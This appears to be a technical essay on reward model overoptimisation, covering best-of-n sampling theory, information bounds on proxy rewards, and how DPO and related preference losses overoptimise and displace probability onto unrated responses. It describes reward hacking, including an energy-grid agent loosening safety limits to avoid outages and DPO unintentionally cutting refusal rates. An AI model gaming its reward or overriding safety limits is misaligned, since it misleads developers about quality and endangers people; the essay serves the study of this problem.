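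A fall from a peak and a fall below the starting point therefore need different explanations. Independent errors can cause a fall from a peak if their distribution is lumpy or heavy-tailed. Best-of-n can end up below the reference policy only if the errors depend on the response and raise the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones.

When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model without a penalty, its true quality ended up below its starting point. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* attributes such falls to the policy leaving the range of behaviour that the reference policy covers. This explanation is consistent with reward model errors that depend on the response. But a fall during training is weaker evidence about those errors than a fall under best-of-n sampling would be, because reinforcement learning doesn't reweight responses exactly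 as the argument requires and can also damage a model in ways that the reward model's score doesn't reflect.

### When errors depend on the response

The dependence of a reward model's error on true quality can be subtle. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores responses exactly right when their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the rest. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so it would look unbiased by most ordinary checks.

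But middling responses with large positive errors now produce nearly all the extreme scores. The average gold reward is 0.74 for responses with a proxy reward above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.32 for those above 4, because 99.8% of the responses that score this high are middling. As the threshold rises further, the average goes to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, since a response of quality 1 needs the smallest error of all the middling responses to pass a very high threshold. Their main point still holds, because with independent light-tailed errors the average would grow without limit.

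In that example, gold reward stays above its starting point. It falls much further if the reward model overrates something bad. Suppose quality is normally distributed as before and the reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly. However, one response in 1,000 is gibberish with a quality of −5, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Gold reward under best-of-n then peaks at about 1.9 with 50 draws, falls back to the reference policy's level by about 470 draws, and reaches −2.0 at 1,000.

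On random pairs of responses, this reward model picks the better one 99.8% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. Its few mistakes all involve gibberish, which is rare in random pairs but common among the winners of large pools. This also helps explain why a reward model's accuracy has been a poor guide to the quality of the policies trained on it.

Under best-of-n sampling, a low average error on ordinary responses still limits the average error on selected ones, because no response can become more than n times as likely. An average absolute error of 0.01 points can grow to at most 0.64 points with 64 draws. With 1,000 draws the limit is 10 points, which is too loose to be useful if quality varies by only a few points. A trained policy has no such limit. In the gibberish example, a KL divergence of 6.9 nats is enough for it to produce gibberish every time.

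We can expect a reward model's errors to favour bad responses eventually, because most possible strings of text are worthless and a reference policy produces the small minority that make sense. The reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data, and some will be much too high. Optimising for high scores will then mostly find typical unfamiliar text, which is bad. This can happen even if the errors are unbiased on average over all texts.

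Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect, because its failures can come only from the reference policy's own rare responses.

### Can the curve have more than one peak?

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so the whole curve of gold reward depends on one function. Let r(u) be the average gold reward of responses at rank u. The average gold reward with n draws is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

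Integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to n gives its slope:

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) × |log u| × u^n du

As n grows, the factor u^n gives more weight to ranks near 1. Gold reward at very large n therefore rises or falls depending on whether higher-scoring responses are still better at the very top of the ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this using a proxy whose relationship to the gold reward they controlled. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where gold reward fell as the proxy rose. Under best-of-n sampling, gold reward rose at first and then fell, as the formula predicts.

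They distinguish four possible shapes for the curve:

- Gold reward rises throughout ("monotonic improvement").
- It rises and then falls ("reward hacking").
- It falls and then rises ("reward grokking").
- It falls from the start ("immediate decline").

They also claim to prove that, for any bounded gold reward, the curve either goes in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. If so, a developer could stop looking for a better n as soon as gold reward began to fall. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, relies on the curve having at most one peak.

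The theorem is false as stated. Its proof uses a result by Samuel Karlin that limits how often an integral can change sign as n varies. The result applies when the function inside the integral stays fixed and only a suitable weighting changes with n, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to r(u) × (1/n + log u), which changes with n. Applied correctly, to the formula for f′(n) above, Karlin's result shows only that f′ changes sign at most as often as r′ does.

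An invented example shows that this can be more than once. Let r start at 0 and have a slope of 10 for u between 0 and 0.1, −1 between 0.5 and 0.6, 10 between 0.99 and 1, and 0 everywhere else. Gold reward then goes up, down and up again:

| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 0.928 |
| 8 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.937 |

Khalaf and colleagues classify curves by the slope of r at its two ends, and both slopes are positive here, so they would label this one "monotonic improvement". The slope at u = 0 is not a sound guide to the start of the curve in any case, because with a single draw every rank matters. The reward model that sometimes added 1,000 points gives a less artificial counterexample, since its gold reward rises to 2.29, falls to 0.89 and recovers to 1.50. (Quality has no bounds in that example, but capping it at ±10 would change almost nothing.)

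A narrower version of the theorem is true. If average gold reward rises with rank up to some point and then falls, f has at most one peak. This condition may well hold for many real reward models, and it fits the smooth humps that Gao's team measured. But a developer has to check it, for example by sorting a large pool of responses by proxy reward and measuring how gold reward changes from one slice to the next.

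Khalaf and colleagues also call their result the "inevitability of reward hacking", which goes beyond even the theorem as they state it, because one of the four shapes it permits is gold reward that rises throughout. Their conference slides repeat the claim that there is at most one turning point.

### How much does a reward model need to know?

The gibberish example depended on one particular blind spot in the reward model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable optimiser will do badly with almost any score that contains too little information about what people want.

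Random behaviour is much safer than competent pursuit of a random goal. A robot with an untrained control network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that optimises a random reward function will work hard to bring about whatever scores highly under that function, and the result may look nothing like the world we know. A more ordinary example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them.

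Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if an agent that fully optimises it is to stay above a safety threshold s:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(s, q)

Rewards run from −1 to 1. Here q is slightly above the average true reward the agent would get by optimising the best reward function chosen without any knowledge of people's preferences or the environment. D(s, q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and q. Each possible outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these average chances.

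Suppose s is 0.5 and q is 0.01, so D is about 2.3 bits. If the outcome is an answer to one fixed prompt, p is 1 because a language model can produce any answer, and the theorem requires 2.3 bits. If the outcome is a prompt together with its answer, and there are a million equally likely prompts, p is one in a million and the theorem requires 2.3 million bits. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' main experiments would be far too few for the second case.

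That calculation is much too pessimistic for a real reward model. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because they generalise from the answers they were trained on to new ones. They also start from pretrained language models, which contain much information about human preferences before they are trained on any comparisons.

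Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a version of their theorem in which outcomes form groups and generalisation is perfect within each group but absent between groups. If the million prompts fell into 1,000 equal groups, the requirement would drop to about 2,300 bits. They argue that grouping may hardly help for agents that act in the world, because outcomes in the same group tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. The theorem is more worrying for an agent whose environment can develop in countless ways than for a model that answers single questions.

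They also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing that much information and a strength of KL penalty that let the agent do better than the best policy it could choose with no information. This requires that the policies that look equally good without information differ in true quality. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one a developer has trained.

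## Do preference losses such as DPO overoptimise without a separate reward model?

Preference losses such as DPO do overoptimise, in the sense that quality first rises and then falls as training moves the policy away from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with a separate reward model. Removing that model makes it harder to identify what the policy is exploiting, because the policy also serves as its own reward model.

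### The reward inside the policy

The derivation of DPO starts from the tilted policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute the rescaling factor Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But we can take logarithms and solve for r:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. This leaves the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, which takes little computation. DPO puts this reward into the usual reward-model loss and adjusts the policy's weights directly.

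Let m be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write three preference losses as the average of g(m) over the dataset, each with a different convex function g:

| Margin m | DPO: −log σ(m) | IPO: (m − 1)² | SLiC: max(0, 1 − m) |
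|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) all widen the margin at first. Beyond a margin of 1, SLiC has no further effect, IPO narrows the margin, and DPO keeps widening it, but more and more weakly.

### What β controls

A margin of 1 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 1/β, which is 2 nats at β = 0.5, 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy move far before the loss flattens, and developers use β to set a KL budget.

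The link is loose, however, because the KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over responses sampled from the current policy, whereas a preference loss uses only the pairs in the dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises movement away from the reference policy only on the rated responses. Minimising the DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference policy on any other responses.

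DPO also has a problem with most preference datasets, which record a single choice per pair. The margin that best fits a single choice is infinite, whereas the best margin is finite when annotators split over a pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the policy overfits single-choice data whatever the value of β. In practice, training stops while the margin is still finite, so the final KL divergence depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

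A separate reward model learns from the same labels, but its scores are fixed and finite once training ends, and so is the tilted policy's distance from the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this argument to Azar and colleagues, who reasoned that DPO loses a source of regularisation by removing the learned reward and may drift towards always giving the same response. As a remedy, they proposed IPO, which has a finite target. They also ran a synthetic bandit experiment (a choice among a few options, with no text), in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

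But IPO's target applies to the ratio between two responses, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that this leaves each response's own probability unconstrained. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data cover only some of the possible responses, a policy can minimise IPO's loss exactly and still have an unbounded KL divergence.

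Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain when β does work as intended. Write ρ for m/β, the difference between the two log-ratios. Expanding IPO's loss gives

(βρ − 1)² = 1 − 2βρ + β²ρ²

The middle term widens the margin and the last one restrains it. DPO's loss has the same structure when ρ is small. If the current policy writes the responses in each pair, the restraining term pushes the weights in the same direction as a true KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this holds only near the start of training, while the policy still resembles the one that wrote the data. Nguyen's team checked this on a toy problem with four possible actions. The restraining term and the KL penalty pushed in nearly the same direction at high β, but at low β, where the best policy lies further away, the agreement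 fell quickly and could become negative, so that the restraining term increased the KL divergence.

Values of β also aren't directly comparable across papers. The target for ρ is 1/β in Rafailov's version of IPO and 1/(2β) in the original loss. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β weakens the penalty there.

### The hump again

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how overoptimisation would show up without a reward model, and whether a slight drop in performance in one of its experiments was a case of it.

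Rafailov and colleagues ran the experiment a year later. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries from Stiennon's Reddit dataset and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries, then trained it for one pass through the pairs with each of the three losses at seven values of β, for 63 combinations in total. Four times during training and once at the end, the models summarised 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with the dataset's summary of the same post, with the two shown in random order. The researchers used the models' win rate in place of gold reward.

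For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The runs with the loosest budgets reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs, and then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about three percentage points, so single points on these plots are unreliable, but noise is unlikely to explain the same shape across dozens of runs. The team saw the same pattern when it used DPO and SLiC to train Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on a dataset of conversations.

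IPO ended at a lower KL divergence than the other two for a given β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the argument for a finite target, but those runs may simply not have gone far enough to pass their peak.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. Under the same settings, it moved much further from the reference policy and began to overoptimise almost immediately. In Gao's experiments, the size of the reward model affected where performance peaked, but the size of the policy hardly did. The two results are compatible because, with a preference loss, one network is both the policy and the reward model, so a small policy is also a small reward model.

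Rafailov's team then fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which is Gao's best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a single hump when win rate is plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, but they don't show which formula is right. Neither formula can hold far beyond the measured range, because both eventually drop below zero and a win rate can't.

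### Accuracy, loss and length

Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy gave developers a useful warning that would avoid the need to generate and judge new text. Accuracy here is the share of pairs where the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared within each model size. The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

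The policies seemed likely to be exploiting length, so Rafailov's team retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty added to DPO's loss. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, and improved length-corrected win rates. But the hump remained, so length is evidently only part of the problem, and the researchers thought the penalty might even have made the hump worse.

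When Nguyen's team trained on conversations, length-penalised DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO according to a reward model (83.9% against 81.8%) but a much lower one according to GPT-4 (58.0% against 71.1%). GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large for two judges of the same models.

Rafailov's team also tested how much of the implicit reward length could explain, by regressing the log-ratio of each generated summary on its number of tokens. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than loose ones. The team suggests that models with little capacity or a tight KL budget rely on simple features.

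Some of that correlation probably comes from how the log-ratio is calculated. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and on the policy's own responses it is positive on average, because that average is the KL divergence. Longer responses will therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even if the policy does not favour length. The comparison between model sizes is more informative than the correlation.

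### Is this just overfitting?

A sceptic can object that this is ordinary overfitting and needs no special name, because the policy has no external proxy to exploit. The network trains on a fixed set of examples, gets worse if it trains for too long, and benefits from early stopping.

Rafailov et al. partly concede this point, writing that reward hacking "is not well-defined" for these losses, although the decline looks the same. Overoptimisation requires a proxy reward that is still rising. The implicit reward, the obvious candidate, can't serve as that proxy because its average over the policy's own responses equals, by definition, β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It therefore rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference, in any direction. For example, the 0.69-nat switch to always opening with "Certainly" raises the average implicit reward by 0.69β without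 improving the responses.

The implicit reward isn't a fixed target either. Take the implicit reward of a policy π and score any other policy π′ by the usual objective, average reward minus β times KL divergence. The result is

−β × KL(π′ ‖ π)

This is highest, at zero, when π′ is π itself. Every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so training never optimises the policy further against a fixed score. The implicit reward can rank two responses to the same prompt, but it can't compare responses to different prompts, because the discarded β log Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt. Someone could also freeze the implicit reward at one checkpoint and run best-of-n sampling against it. It would then be an ordinary reward model, with the same kinds of exploits.

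So the concession is right about the word. The claim that this is plain overfitting fares less well. In the runs with loose budgets, the decline began a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice. Memorising old pairs doesn't help with new ones, so each fresh batch is in effect a small held-out test. Rafailov's team also describe computing their loss and accuracy on held-out prompts. If overfitting were the whole story, a rising held-out loss should go with a falling win rate, and they found no such relationship. (A plot of held-out loss still improving within a run while its win rate fell would be stronger evidence, and they don't report one.)

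The policy is better described as generalising from the rated pairs to similar pairs, but not to the text it now writes itself. Whether to call that overfitting is partly a matter of taste, but the distinction matters in practice because the standard check for overfitting, performance on held-out comparisons, won't catch this failure.

### Larger models, more epochs

Rafailov's models were small and dated by 2024 standards. A year later, Nguyen's team repeated the test with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. At β = 0.01, plain DPO and the length-penalised version both overoptimised: their scores peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then fell. The team used the same gold reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results, so a mismatch between annotators and GPT-4 can't explain the fall.

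Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on the Reddit summaries with DPO, also at β = 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the model they had started from:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% |

After four epochs the policy was clearly worse than the starting model. The sceptic's objection is strongest here, because the later epochs repeat the same pairs. The result also comes from a single dataset, and the starting model was already a competent chatbot with little to gain from it. It does show that having 8 billion parameters does not prevent this decline. None of these experiments used a larger model, so they don't show how the peak moves at the sizes companies deploy.

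### Training on fresh responses

Collecting new pairs from the current policy should help if the problem is text that the data don't cover. According to Nguyen's team, a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues compared this approach with training on a fixed dataset. Both overoptimised, but training on a fixed dataset lost more quality as KL divergence grew. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the data convincingly explained the difference.

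However, the new responses must be rated, usually by a reward model, which brings back the old problem of overoptimising a reward model alongside the new one. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes fully online training as vulnerable to reward hacking for this reason. It recommends a much less risky compromise of fewer than ten rounds, each with a fresh but fixed dataset.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after training in rounds like these. Scores on school maths (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) changed only slightly, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, didn't fall systematically. These results are good evidence that the model kept its abilities but weak evidence that it didn't reward hack, because Zhang's iterative DPO model picked up the implanted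 formatting bias while its maths score rose.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training, which for DPO means a large β, amplifies reward hacking when the same reasoning model is later trained online. If this is right, a low KL divergence after DPO poorly predicts how the model will behave under further optimisation.

### Spending the KL budget pair by pair

Standard DPO uses one β for every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair. Without training extra models, the method estimates how the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses would change if β were slightly lower or higher. It moves the policy's token scores a little further from the reference policy's to imitate a lower β, and a little closer to imitate a higher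 one. If a lower β would separate the two responses better, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If a higher β would, it gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

Lee's team compared KL divergence and win rate for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on conversations at four values of β. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO, which repeatedly updates the reference policy with more recent versions of the trained one, moved further from the original than either method and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. The judge was PairRM, a learned ranking model that may itself be exploitable. The team also plotted the results as a Pareto frontier, which leaves out any run that has a higher KL divergence and a lower win rate than another, as runs past their peak do. The comparison therefore shows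 which method achieves a higher win rate at a given KL divergence, but gives little evidence on whether ε-DPO's win rate still rises and then falls as KL divergence grows.

For 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models the team reported benchmark results, taking the rivals' scores from earlier publications:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
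| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| SLiC | 26.9 | 27.5 | 26.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO (gradual updates) | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

TR-DPO beats ε-DPO on raw win rate but loses once the benchmark corrects for length, so its answers are probably longer. IPO, the loss that held KL divergence lowest in Rafailov's experiments, scores below DPO here. SimPO scores above DPO without using a reference policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference policy, so nothing in its loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Staying close to the reference policy evidently does little by itself to improve scores on these benchmarks. The table gives no KL divergences, however, so we can't tell from a model's score whether it is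 near its peak or already past it.

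## Why can a preference loss favour responses that nobody rated?

A preference loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Training can widen that difference by making the preferred response more likely, or by making both rated responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Probabilities must add up to one, so the lost probability goes to responses that no annotator has compared.

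Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and annotators have compared two of them. The numbers are invented, and β is 1:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unrated | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| X | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Z | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.10 | 1.39 |

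Policy X is what the developer wanted. Policy Y has the same loss, because the preferred response is again three times as likely as the rejected one, but it nearly always gives the unrated response. Policy Z has the lowest loss, even though the preferred response is only a tenth as likely as before training. The comparison contains no information about whether the unrated response is excellent or terrible.

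A true KL penalty would heavily penalise Y and Z. But the DPO loss can equally be derived from a penalty that covers only the rated responses. In a KL divergence, a response whose probability changes by a factor t contributes its reference probability times t log t. This is negative when t is below 1, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Over all responses the total can't be negative, but if only the rated ones count, cutting their probability makes it negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus. Pipano and colleagues show that, as a result, every optimal policy under the narrower penalty cuts each rated response to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unrated response has at least as high a reward. With two rated responses and countless unrated ones, that condition will nearly always hold.

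None of this shows that training will find Y or Z. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, a training step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the unrated one's unchanged, so the preferred response would always gain probability. A real language model computes every response's probability from the same weights, so a step that raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's also changes the probabilities of other responses.

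### The null-space argument

Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to show how much freedom the loss leaves the policy. They represent a policy as a list of log-ratios, one for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each rated pair is a row with 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by this list gives the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, which the loss depends on.

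Stacking the rows gives a matrix Q. Two policies have the same loss on every pair if their log-probabilities differ by a list of numbers that Q turns into zeros. The set of all such lists is the null space of Q. For example, moving from policy X to policy Y changes the three log-probabilities by −3.00, −3.00 and +1.57, and the row (1, −1, 0) turns this into zero. The null space is enormous for real data. In the Reddit experiments, Q has at most 92,000 rows, one per pair, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 summaries of 50 tokens.

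The smallest example from Rafailov's team has one prompt and three responses. One label prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has rated y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. Writing a policy as the probabilities of the three responses, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) both minimise the loss, as do policies even closer to (0, 0, 1). They count (0, 0, 1) itself as a minimum, though strictly it is a limit, because the log-ratio of a response with zero probability is undefined.

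Rafailov's team also state a general proposition that infinitely many policies minimise the loss while putting weight on unrated responses, provided two conditions hold. First, every prompt must have some response that is missing from the data, which is always true of text. Second, it must be possible to change the log-ratios of the rated responses alone without changing any margin. Every preference dataset satisfies the second condition, because lowering the log-ratios of all the rated responses to a prompt by the same amount changes no margin, although Rafailov's team describe it as harder to satisfy and suggest conflicting labels as one way to do so.

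Conflicting labels matter because they give DPO's loss a minimum. With only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no policy reaches a minimum. The argument still largely holds in practice, because training stops at a finite margin and infinitely many policies share that margin.

A more serious limit is that the proposition describes the loss but not how training changes the policy. If the reference policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a third each, it already minimises the loss in the three-response example. The two labels' effects on the policy cancel out, so training on both together would leave it unchanged.

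### One pair in a small tree

To see how this freedom affects training, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy model of text generation. Each sequence consists of three choices among three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on three of these as demonstrations, then on a single preference pair made from two of the demonstrations. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

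All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, much of it to just a few. The two sequences in the pair could lose most of their probability. The trends looked similar at every β. DPO's results were noisy, and in one run the preferred sequence kept a large share of the probability, as one would expect from a loss with many equally good solutions.

The researchers chose the extreme case of a single pair to exaggerate the problem. The sequences are also neither good nor bad, so the experiment shows that probability moves away from the rated responses, but not whether this does any harm.

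### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred responses' probability "likelihood displacement". The displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced both kinds with very simple training. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three language models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. These figures show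 the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts. Skipping the initial fine-tuning or using IPO gave similar results.

The reason lies in the model's last layer, which holds a vector for every token. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its vector with a hidden state, another vector that summarises the text so far. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number measures agreement. Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), which points entirely towards agreement. Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three tokens started at 60%, 30% and 10%, they end at 10%, 2% and 88%.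 The loss has fallen because "No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely.

Razin's team prove that other tokens gain probability according to how closely their vectors align with the preferred response's vector minus the rejected response's. When the two responses are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder may point towards tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

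For longer responses, a similarity score can be derived from the model's hidden states. It is the dot product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in higher-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several teams attribute the falls to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways, so they agree less than they seem to.

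The starting model also affects which responses gain probability. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), an unrated response that was already likely after fine-tuning can gain the probability that the rated ones lose. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a more reassuring result. After one training step on one pair, the preferred response and others similar in meaning became more likely, while unrelated ones hardly changed in probability. When training combines many pairs, the same spillover between responses could still lower the preferred response's probability.

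Razin's team found the worst effects when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a general-purpose reward model picked the preferred one. Although nobody had rewarded the models for complying, DPO on these pairs cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

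Pairs of two refusals caused the drop in refusals, but training only on pairs of two compliant answers also caused one. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop and raised refusals above their starting rate. Keeping more than 15% made refusals drop again. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but increased refusals by less.

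### Is a falling likelihood a bad sign?

Refusals are an unusual case, but a moderate fall in the likelihood of preferred responses often accompanies better answers. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on preferred responses first, so these resemble its own samples. Averaged over those samples, the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's equals minus the forward KL divergence, so the average can't be positive. Any change to the policy, good or bad, therefore lowers the average log-likelihood of such responses.

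Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this fall and found that win rate rose and then declined, much as it did against ordinary KL divergence. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement. This follows arithmetically if the preferred responses match typical samples. It need not hold if they are the best of several samples, because a policy can then make them more likely by making the other responses less likely.

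Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained with DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC, at six settings each, and tracked the likelihood of held-out responses. The best policies were usually in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap between preferred and rejected ones, and had the highest value of neither. A curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability about 25% better than a straight line, though a curve has an extra constant and so can't fit worse. The judge was a learned reward model, so the peak in win probability could partly reflect the judge's errors.

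Lower likelihood was associated with more varied answers, and higher likelihood with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests. Shi's team suggest watching the ten most probable next tokens for signs that likelihood has fallen too far. With DPO and IPO, probability at first spread more evenly among the ten tokens and later concentrated again, often around the time win probability peaked. With the SLiC variant, the ten tokens' combined probability fell instead, and the text became more random. A developer could monitor both signs without paying for a judge.

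Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, treat the fall as a defect in DPO. They calculate how sensitive the loss is to each response's probability, and find that the ratio of the two sensitivities is

(sensitivity to rejected) / (sensitivity to preferred) = π(preferred) / π(rejected)

If the rejected response is a hundred times less likely than the preferred one, the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to the rejected response's probability. Training then mainly lowers that probability, and the preferred response becomes less likely too because the two share many tokens. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar argument from the shape of the logarithm.

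This imbalance depends on the choice of units, because the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model avoids the problem, because its loss is equally sensitive to the two scores. But they measure sensitivity to scores for the reward model and to probabilities for the preference loss, and a score corresponds to a log-probability. A real advantage of a separate reward model is that its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering two of them doesn't force a third to rise.

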